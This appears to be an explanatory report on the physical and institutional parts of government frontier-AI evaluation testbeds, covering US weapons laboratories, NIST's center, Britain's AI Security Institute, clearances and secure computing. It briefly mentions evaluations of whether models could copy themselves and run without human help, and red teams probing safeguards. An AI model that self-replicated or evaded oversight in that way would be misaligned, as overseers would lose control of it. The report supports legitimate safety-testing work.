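# What a government AI evaluation testbed physically and institutionally consists of

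## The parts of a government AI testbed

A government AI testbed is the set of machines, rooms, people, agreements and software that a state uses to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Private companies develop nearly all of them. In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has had that name since autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

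### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in a month and has agreed to give evaluators at CAISI pre-deployment access, meaning access before the public release. The company prepares the version it intends to sell and a reduced-safeguard version, from which its engineers have removed some or all of the refusals and filters. Evaluators want the second version because refusals hide what a model can do. If the model refuses every question about nerve agents, evaluators learn about its safeguards but not how well it could answer.

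Unclassified work can start the same day. The company opens an account for the evaluators, who send questions to its servers over an encrypted connection. They cannot send questions that draw on the government's secret knowledge of chemical weapons this way, because the questions would end up in readable form on a commercial machine. For those questions, a courier carries the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, into a locked and alarmed room whose computers have no internet connection. Technicians check that the file arrived unaltered and install it. They then run some harmless questions that the company's servers have already answered. If the two sets of answers differ much, the installation is faulty and any later score would mean little.

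Chemists with security clearances now ask the model several hundred secret questions, repeating each one several times because a model's answers vary from run to run. Software logs the answers and scores those that have a fixed solution, and the chemists grade the rest on a written scale. A few answers can't be graded on paper. If two experts disagree about whether a procedure would work, for example, a laboratory tests a harmless substitute for it. The logs stay in the room, and the company receives a report on what its model could do. If none of the company's staff hold clearances, the report leaves out the questions and probably much of the detail. At the end, the technicians erase the weights or lock them away, as the agreement requires.

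This test is imaginary, but most of its steps have counterparts in practice. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. However, the locked room would probably belong to another organization, since the center's role is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, according to its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

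### The seven parts

Each step in the example depends on something that a government must already have or must get:

- Secure computing: servers that can run a frontier model and that officials have approved for secret data.
- Accredited rooms: places where people may lawfully read, discuss and store the questions and answers.
- Access to the model: an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, early enough for the results to matter.
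- Legal protection of the developer's secrets: contracts and statutes that keep an unreleased model, and what evaluators learn about it, away from competitors and the public.
- Cleared technical staff: people who understand both AI models and the weapon or attack in question, and whom the government trusts with secrets.
- Laboratories for physical checks: benches where scientists can find out whether a model's advice works in practice, or whether novices do better with it.
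- Shared software: programs that put questions to models, record and score the answers, and confine an AI agent while it works, together with the question sets.

The physical parts of a testbed are computers, rooms and laboratories, which a government can buy or build. The institutional parts are access to models, legal protection and clearances, which consist of agreements, laws and official decisions about people. Staff fit neither category, though the clearance process decides which of them can work. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but each secure network needs its own installation and its own approval. Spending on the physical parts does not make up for a gap in the institutional ones. New servers in a vault cannot be used for secret questions until an official has formally accepted the risk, and a cleared chemist cannot test a model without access to it.

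Laboratories are part of a testbed because written answers are an imperfect guide to real harm. They can be used for uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. Practice is still unsettled, so the center released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment in November 2026.

A testbed also needs good questions. Many question sets are held-out tests, kept secret so that models cannot train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes an unclassified example, DualChem, which has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard contract for joint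 work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. With 600 questions, sampling error on a score near 50% is about four percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.04). DualChem can therefore distinguish a leading model from an average one, but it cannot rank two models that are a point apart.

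### Secrets, clearances and rooms

The United States classifies information at three levels, according to the harm a leak could do. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, information is Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Agencies put some of the most sensitive material into compartments that require further approval to access. Nuclear weapons information has its own category, Restricted Data, which is classified by statute from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Britain's three levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

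A clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. Before an agency decides, investigators look into things like the person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. To see a particular file, a cleared person also needs a work-related reason, which officials call a need to know. For example, a chemist with a Top Secret clearance has no automatic right to read a question set about centrifuges.

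Rooms go through a similar process. An accredited facility is a room or building approved for handling classified information, and the requirements are stricter at higher classification levels. For compartmented intelligence, they cover wall construction, locks, alarms, soundproofing, and which devices people may bring in. Phones must stay outside, and an AI engineer who wants to look up an error message online has to leave the room.

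The computers inside are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to any less secure network. Software, updates and model weights enter on physical media after inspection, or through hardware that passes data in only one direction. This protects the test questions and the weights, but it slows work. Getting a missing software library, which takes a minute to download on an ordinary computer, may require a written request.

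Every federal computer system also needs an authorization to operate, which is an agency's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it. A senior official reviews the system's safeguards and known weaknesses, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The authorization covers one system in one configuration. A significant change can require a new review, which could happen often in a testbed that takes in a new model every few weeks. Testing can move much faster if officials authorize the testbed once, with a standing procedure for swapping models, than if they review each new model separately.

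### Testing over a network and testing on one's own machines

When evaluators test over a network connection, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. This is cheap and quick because the evaluators need little more than an account and their own software. But the developer's servers receive every question, the evaluators must trust the developer about which version is answering, and the developer can limit or end their access.

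Testing on the government's own machines reverses most of this. The test questions stay in-house, and the evaluators know exactly which file they are running and can study or modify the model as far as the agreement allows. But they need powerful hardware. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them (1,128 gigabytes) holds such a model with little room to spare. That server can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than the wiring and cooling in an ordinary secure office can handle. The government must also protect the weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer, so a theft from the testbed would take away the company's control of its product and could give hostile groups a version without safeguards.

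In an intermediate arrangement, a cloud company may run the servers for the government in a classified cloud region, a group of data centers for Secret or Top Secret work that is separate from its public service. Researchers are also working on software that would let the developer keep its weights secret and the evaluator keep its questions secret. NIST's *Announcement* covers a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for this kind of research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source tools for computing across organizational boundaries. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot with Google that used non-public questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. The pilot suggests that a developer and an evaluator can work together without simply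 handing over the weights or the questions. It is much harder to know whether security officials would accept such software to protect classified questions.

### What "testbed" means in a Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise" equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies, including AI systems. The testing is meant to help evaluate how well they function, how usable they are and how far people can trust them. Four senators introduced the bill on February 26, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee.

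The words "mechanism" and "virtual" make the definition very broad. It covers both a building full of servers and a program on a rented machine. It sets no requirements for security, staff or ownership, or for whether evaluators have a copy of the model or access it over a network. Whoever carries out the law therefore decides nearly everything that makes a testbed for dangerous abilities expensive, although another section of the bill mentions classified testbeds.

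The word "transparent" in the definition is hard to apply to a classified testbed. Outsiders cannot inspect a test built on secret questions, and only people with the right clearances and the same question set can replicate it. A classified testbed could meet the definition if transparency toward cleared reviewers is enough, but the definition does not specify whether it is.

NIST uses the word "testbed" for quite different things. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a program in which researchers and developers try out models on data the models have not seen. The program began with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science. Both this program and a secure store of weapons questions meet the bill's definition of a testbed, so an agency could truthfully say it has an AI testbed and still be unable to run the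 test imagined above.

### The three names of the Commerce center

CAISSI has had two earlier names, which appear in older documents. According to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, the government announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's leaflet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2025) already uses the second name.

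The center's third name, CAISSI, came with a change of vocabulary across the government. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new name appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), dated October 12, so the center was most likely renamed in the two weeks between. Usage remains mixed. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still wrote "AI". S. 3952, drafted before the order, would establish the center in law under its second name.

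Britain's institute was also called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, so in documents from 2024 that name can refer to either country's institute.

### Inherited, borrowed and built

The parts of a testbed also differ in where a government gets them, which largely determines what they cost and who can take them away. Inherited parts are those the state owned before 2023, when neither country yet had an institute for testing frontier models. The American weapons laboratories, with their vaults, secure computers and cleared scientists, are the main example. These laboratories have built up approvals over decades, but they also have other work to do.

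A government rents or borrows some parts of its testbed. It rents space in a classified cloud region and borrows the model itself, since the weights remain the developer's property and CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. One agency can also borrow from another, though seldom for free. Under S. 3952, NIST could use the Energy Department's computers, testbeds and experts only under an agreement to reimburse the cost, unless the responsible secretary waived that requirement.

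Some parts, such as the secret questions used to test an AI model and the software that scores its answers, were built new because nothing suitable existed. The U.S. Senate bill would require agencies to use existing solutions "to the maximum extent practicable".

Some parts have mixed origins. New AI servers in an old weapons-laboratory vault have to be counted separately from the vault, because the government bought the servers but already had the vault. DualChem is new, and the government chose its subject, but a private company did much of the work on it.

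## What the US government already had before 2023

Most of what the US government could already use for AI testing belonged to the Energy Department, which had built it to maintain nuclear warheads. The department owns three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. Contractors run all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside the department in 2000. NIST, which would later host the civilian testing center, had far less to start with.

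### The laboratories and their staff

NNSA's fiscal 2022 budget overview lists 9,410 people at Los Alamos, 7,274 at Livermore and 13,013 at Sandia, a total of just under 30,000. The totals depend on who is counted. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL Regular Employee Population and Demographics* (2022) gives 9,677 regular employees for fiscal 2021, but a workforce of 13,494 including students, contractors, craft workers and visiting staff. Many of these people know nothing about weapons design, so the totals are only an upper limit on the number of experts.

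Those experts are hard to find elsewhere. Anyone who works with weapons design information must be able to get the department's Q clearance, which requires US citizenship, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed for Overseeing Contractor Workforce Recruitment and Retention Efforts* (2024), an audit for Congress. Much of the work also requires hands-on experience inside the weapons complex. A new evaluation institute could hire machine learning engineers from companies, but it would have to recruit people who know how a nuclear weapon works from these laboratories or their retirees.

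The laboratories' work also goes beyond American warheads. NNSA's missions include stopping the spread of weapons knowledge and responding to a terrorist with a nuclear device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). Some of the staff therefore already thought about what a would-be bomb maker needs to know and where they would get stuck. Writing and grading test questions for an AI model takes much the same judgment. But the staff's time was scarce, because by 2024 NNSA was running seven warhead modernization programs at once.

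### Computers for simulating explosions

The laboratories own very large computers because the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads by exploding them. It carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before a moratorium began in 1992, and scientists have since assessed the aging stockpile largely through simulations. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program (ASC), which started in 1995, pays for the computers and software.

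The laboratories' supercomputers became much faster between 2012 and 2018. Livermore's Sequoia, at 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second), was the fastest computer in the world in June 2012, and Los Alamos's Trinity later reached 41.5 petaflops, according to NNSA. Livermore's Sierra, which arrived in 2018, had a peak speed of 125 petaflops and still ranked third in the world in November 2020, according to NNSA. Weapons scientists used Sierra to assess how warheads would perform, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sierra*. The three laboratories share the largest machines over a classified network.

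A new supercomputer often spends its first months on open research and then switches to classified work. Sequoia completed this switch in April 2013, according to R&D World's *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013). Sierra also began with general science, including cancer research, before NNSA air-gapped it and limited it to classified work, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US nuclear weapons agency plans private cloud move*. After the switch, a company engineer without a clearance can no longer log in to help fix problems with a model.

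The buildings may be worth as much to a testbed as the computers, because a site that already has guards, heavy power lines and cooling plant can add a few racks of new servers much more easily than an office building can. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources*, updated in March 2025, lists a main computing facility with 48,000 square feet of floor and 85 megawatts of power for systems, plus a separate supply for cooling. The 85 megawatts would run 8,500 AI servers at 10 kilowatts each, but it must also power the facility's other systems. These include El Capitan, the 2.79-exaflop successor to Sierra (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops).

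### Why a weapons supercomputer is not yet a testbed

Sierra was big enough to run a very large model, so size was not the obstacle. It had 17,280 Nvidia graphics chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and a trillion-weight model that takes up a terabyte would fill 63 of them. Doubling that number to leave room for the memory a model uses while it answers would still take less than one percent of the machine's chips.

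Even that one percent would have been hard to get. *2022 ASC Computing Strategy* (Hoang, Lang and colleagues, 2022) said that the program's computers "consistently run at or near full capacity" and put utilization at 80–98%. Scientists apply for time on the largest machines through a proposal process that follows the weapons program's priorities, and a single large job can occupy a whole machine for months. An AI test would have to displace some of this work or fit into the gaps. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in 2023 that demand would exceed the planned upgrades even with the new machine, El Capitan.

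Physics simulations and language models also call for different hardware. Simulation codes have historically relied on 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Language models work well with 16 or even 8 bits, and chip makers have designed for the larger AI market. Hoang and colleagues treated this shift as a problem to manage, and the National Academies doubted whether the newer low-precision chips would suit weapons codes. The program therefore had good reasons to buy machines that a model tester would not have chosen. Sierra could run neural networks, but it was not bought to serve a frontier model.

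The software needed more work than the chips. On a supercomputer, a scientist submits a job to a queue, waits, gets some processors for a limited time and collects the output. A language model that people can talk to has to stay in memory and answer questions as they arrive. Evaluators could run a fixed list of questions as a queued job, but a chemist who wants to follow up on an odd answer needs a model that stays running, as do most tests of AI agents.

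Three Sandia engineers have described what it takes to add one. Beltre, Ogden and Pedretti (2025), in *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center*, worked with two new supercomputers, Hops and El Dorado, that had plenty of graphics chips but no provision for permanent services. The steps were roughly these:

1. Staff download the model's complete files on a connected machine, including the license, and copy them to local storage.
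2. They start an open-source program, vLLM, that loads the model and answers requests, with settings that stop it from looking for the internet.
3. They cut the model's maximum input to fit the hardware. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, accepts 10 million tokens (word fragments) by default, and the engineers capped it at 65,536 on a Hops node with four 80-gigabyte chips.
4. A system operator reconfigures the node so that users elsewhere on the network can reach it.

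Starting a large model could take 30 minutes or more. Packaged software ran under one launch tool but crashed under another, because the tools were built on different assumptions about who was running it. The team solved these ordinary engineering problems, but in 2022 Hoang and colleagues were still investigating how to launch such packages on the weapons program's machines. They also warned that solutions from open computing often cannot go onto classified systems.

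Security officials then have to accept the model itself. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide for staff treats downloading a model like installing software. Before running a model on their own allocation of the machines, users must identify the exact version, find out who made it and where, read the license, and check what is known about the training data. They also check the file format, since some formats can hide executable code. A security officer settles doubtful cases, and an approval can later be revoked. The guide is meant for scientists who want an AI assistant, and some of its rules would hinder evaluators. It bars models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from Energy Department equipment, even when the weights are public. A laboratory that wanted to test a DeepSeek model for weapons knowledge would need an exemption or a machine the rules don't cover.

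Livermore's own model service gives some idea of how long all this takes. It launched on two unclassified networks in September 2024 and on the classified one seven months later, in April 2025, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025). A second set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) shows that by October 2025 the classified version ran a 70-billion-weight open model from Meta on four Nvidia H100 chips. The default limit is 20 requests a minute, so asking 600 questions ten times each would take five hours. That rate is fast enough for a question set, but the model was well behind frontier models.

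Los Alamos National Laboratory took about as long with a stronger model. In January 2025 it announced that Venado, a 2024 machine with 2,560 Nvidia chips suited to AI, would move to a classified network and run OpenAI's models. By late August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Some of those months probably went on equipment and contracts, not approvals, but both laboratories needed more than half a year even though they had classified networks, cleared staff and suitable chips.

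### The older "AI testbeds"

The laboratories had systems called AI testbeds before 2023, but these were for trying out computer chips. In October 2020 NNSA bought systems from SambaNova, a chip startup, for Livermore and Los Alamos, each with eight processors for training and running AI models, according to ExecutiveBiz's *SambaNova, NNSA Partner on AI Computing Initiatives at Two National Labs* (2020). The Next Platform reported that Livermore connected its system to an existing supercomputer and had already connected another supercomputer to a machine from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Engineers wanted to know whether such hardware could speed up scientific work.

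Argonne National Laboratory, an Energy Department science laboratory near Chicago, announced its AI Testbed in November 2021, according to HPCwire's *Argonne's ALCF Launches Its AI Testbed, Details Systems* (2021). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility describes the aim in *ALCF AI Testbed* as evaluating the "usability and performance" of machine learning applications on new chips. A typical experiment there runs the same program on several kinds of hardware and compares speed or energy use. A model evaluation instead changes the model from one test to the next, and the hardware hardly matters as long as it works. Chip comparisons don't need secret questions about weapons, a version of the model without safeguards, or an expert to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

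The shared name "testbed" can cause confusion, as it does at NIST. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* reports dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. It describes their testing with the same three adjectives as the Senate bill's definition.

Some of the older testbeds are nonetheless useful for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The department runs testbeds and computing systems for every category of information it handles, including classified data, and its staff have since used some of them for this purpose. The laboratories also gained engineers who can get unfamiliar AI hardware working and know its makers. In 2022, the laboratories still lacked a set of questions to ask a frontier model and a developer's permission to ask them on a government machine.

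### Information that is secret from birth

For nuclear questions, the Energy Department's role also rests on law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced a 1946 act, sets Restricted Data apart from other secrets. The federal rules, as reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data that the government has declassified or removed from the category no longer count, which is why textbooks can explain how a reactor works.

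Information ordinarily becomes classified when an official with the authority to classify it judges how much harm its release could do and assigns it a level. Restricted Data is "born classified", in the words of a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Any information that fits the definition is classified automatically unless someone has declassified it, and the Energy Department only determines whether it fits. Restricted Data also has the three usual levels, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data.

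If a model that learned only from public sources produced a correct detail of a warhead that was still secret, its answer would meet this definition as soon as it appeared, even on a company's server. A new recipe for a nerve agent would not become secret in this way, since someone would first have to classify it. Courts have not settled how far the rule binds private citizens. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, written without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

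Evaluators therefore have to treat both the questions and the answers in a test of nuclear knowledge as possible Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010), only someone an agency has trained and appointed for the task may review a document that might contain it. A test that produces thousands of answers requires a lot of review, and even a one-page summary for the developer may have to wait for it.

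### The Q and L clearances

The Energy Department also has its own clearances, a historical accident that Congress never corrected. The letter Q comes from the Personnel Security Questionnaire that applicants filled in for the early atomic program, according to ClearanceJobs' *The FOIA Process Demystified* (2023). Q marked the highest access, and L later replaced two lower grades, P and S. The rest of the government adopted Secret and Top Secret. When agencies later tried to recognize each other's clearances, they kept the separate names but standardized the background checks.

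A Q clearance now roughly corresponds to Top Secret and an L clearance to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs. However, an L holder may see ordinary Secret information but only the Confidential level of Restricted Data, so most weapons design work requires a Q clearance.

An evaluator at NIST with a Top Secret clearance also needs the Energy Department's authorization before taking part in a test on warhead design. According to NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Security*, the department can rely on another agency's current clearance instead of starting a new background check, although its rules call for a negative drug test. The second approval is therefore mostly paperwork, and waiting times for a first clearance are a larger problem for a new institute. But the Energy Department still controls who takes part in nuclear-related tests, whichever agency leads AI evaluation. It has no comparable control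 over chemical, biological or cyber tests.

### NIST's starting position

NIST's main asset was its expertise in measurement. By 2023 it had spent decades comparing software from competing developers. In its face recognition tests, companies submitted compiled programs, and NIST staff ran them on photographs the companies had never seen. This was essentially a held-out test on the evaluator's own machine. The work gave NIST experience in designing fair comparisons, estimating error and dealing with firms that disliked their scores. NIST may also have been easier for companies to work with because its aim was measurement rather than regulation or policing.

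NIST's physical assets were much weaker. The agency does most of its work openly, at campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. As far as is publicly known, it had little classified space and no AI computing on the scale of the weapons laboratories. According to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), 63% of NIST's research facilities and 69% of its other facilities fell short of the Commerce Department's own standard for acceptable condition. For at least five years, NIST's risk office had ranked the state of the buildings as the greatest threat to the agency's mission.

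Thomas, writing for the American Institute of Physics, described photographs of corroded pipes, a leaking ceiling and a laboratory full of dust at NIST. Many of the buildings date from the 1950s and 1960s, and a member of the National Academies committee put the maintenance backlog at $834 million, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. The committee endorsed a plan to more than triple the construction and maintenance budget for over a decade.

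The committee was concerned with precision instruments, which need steady temperature and clean air, so its findings are weak evidence of whether NIST could test software. A team that sends questions to a company's server can work in a shabby building, but a classified server room needs reliable power, cooling and a sound roof, as well as locks and alarms. At NIST in early 2023, such a room would have competed for money with repairs to laboratories the agency already could not maintain.

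## How Britain built an evaluation institute from 2023

In early 2023 Britain had no organization for testing frontier models and no public computer as powerful as those at the American weapons laboratories. But the British government funded a testing team earlier and on a larger scale than the US government did. By the end of 2025 the team had tested more than 30 advanced models.

### From taskforce to institute

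In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding, as Computer Weekly reported. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

The taskforce's original mission also included finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed in the parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the institute kept the testing and safety research, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). DSIT also specified that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe and is not responsible for release decisions.

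Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the institute's current name, AI Security Institute, on February 14, 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute had been testing models for chemical, biological and cyber abilities since early 2024, so the new name probably changed its emphasis more than its work.

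A larger reorganization came in the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT. The institute's new home is the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models.

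The institute's leadership also changed that year. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who used that title in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

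### Money and staff

In November 2023 the government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Chancellor Rachel Reeves pledged £240 million in the June 2025 spending review. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the pledge works out at £60–80 million a year.

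Government backing had reached £360 million by May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The article contrasts this with the roughly $10 million that the American center was due to receive that year. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets several years of British money against one year of American money. But Britain's annual £60–80 million, about $80–107 million at the article's exchange rate, is still eight to eleven times the American figure.

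HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the newest funding, an additional £120 million, on October 24, 2026. If none of it overlaps with the earlier £360 million, the total since 2023 is £480 million. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the October 28 Budget included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms.

The technical staff grew from almost nothing. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at more than 30 that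 May.

In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan 2026). This is hard to reconcile with The Star's figure from May of roughly 100 employees in total, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The journalists may have counted only the technical staff.

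In its first months, the taskforce preferred to measure its team by combined years of frontier AI experience. This total rose from 3 in June 2023 to more than 50 in September, 150 in October and 168 in January 2024. It is a poor guide to capacity because it doesn't distinguish full-time staff from academics who kept their university posts, and because ten years spent designing new training methods may be little help in writing a chemistry test.

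### How the taskforce hired so quickly

Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but DSIT's most senior civil servant was accountable for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and the ordinary conflict-of-interest policy covered its appointments. Its speed therefore probably came from the prime minister's support rather than special powers. The first director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running the prime minister's domestic private office, so he knew how to get decisions from the rest of government. In August 2026 the government chose Ilott to lead a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

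Pay mattered too. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star, far more than most civil servants with similar responsibilities. The institute does this by adding an allowance for technical skills to an ordinary civil service salary. The best-paid recruits still earn a small fraction of what they could elsewhere, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay long.

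The early recruits came from companies and universities. Leung had worked at OpenAI. Yarin Gal became a research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined later to lead work on AI's effects on society. Hiring well-known researchers made it easier to recruit others. In July 2023 a candidate told Hogarth that the taskforce might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as research director about seven months later.

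Some appointments were short-lived. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, returned to university work and advocacy after about six months. The taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 she had agreed to work with the institute in some other way.

Outside organizations filled many of the gaps. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern new technology, worked for the taskforce on secondment while keeping their own jobs. Trail of Bits, a security consulting firm, worked on cyber risks. ARC Evals, another nonprofit, had already tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models could copy themselves and operate without human help, so the taskforce could start from an existing method. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* also lists Gryphon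 Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Faculty, a British AI company.

The number of partners reached 11 by the end of October 2023, according to Hogarth (2023), and passed 20 by February 2024. Such partners let a small team cover several fields at once, but they keep much of the know-how, and a government that relies on them for long may have to keep paying for it.

In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, to work more closely with the US government and recruit people who would not move to London. An American, Xander Davies, who was 25 in May 2026, leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. An international staff helps with open research but complicates work that involves secret test questions. Lengthy security vetting can keep experts without a long history of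 living in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

### Where the computers and the secrets came from

The taskforce got its first computing power from 10DS, the data science team in the prime minister's office. Researchers needed it to study the inner workings of models and to fine-tune them (train them further on selected examples). Testing a commercial model over a network takes much less computing power, and evaluators can rent the few machines they need from commercial cloud companies.

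For larger experiments, the government promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers. Its main machine was to be Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that taskforce staff helped set up. The taskforce predicted in its second progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that these steps would "fundamentally change" the projects its researchers could take on. But most of the machine did not yet exist, and the complete system, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, did not open until July 2025, well over a year after the institute began testing unreleased models.

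Isambard-AI is also a university computer for open research. It suits experiments on models with public weights, but it doesn't replace an air-gapped system for work involving classified questions or a developer's secret weights. Britain had made more progress on computing power than on secure computing.

The institute got its classified knowledge from people and agencies that already had it. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could test models for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. It said the institute would draw on specialists from defense and national security. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Some staff also came from the intelligence agencies.

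The institute then joined GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in a formal research partnership, the new Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started with £8 million from the government, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. These agencies could tell the institute which attacks and weapons worried them and which facts were too dangerous to include in a published test.

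### The promises made at Bletchley

None of this was much use without models to test. Before the summit, Sunak had announced that leading companies would give the taskforce priority access to their systems. The taskforce described this in September 2023 as a commitment to "deep model access". But when the institute replaced the taskforce two months later, DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for the new body.

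At the summit, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, so a company could legally release a model without showing it to the institute first. The parties still had to settle how early testers would get access, how long they would have, and whether they would see a version without safeguards.

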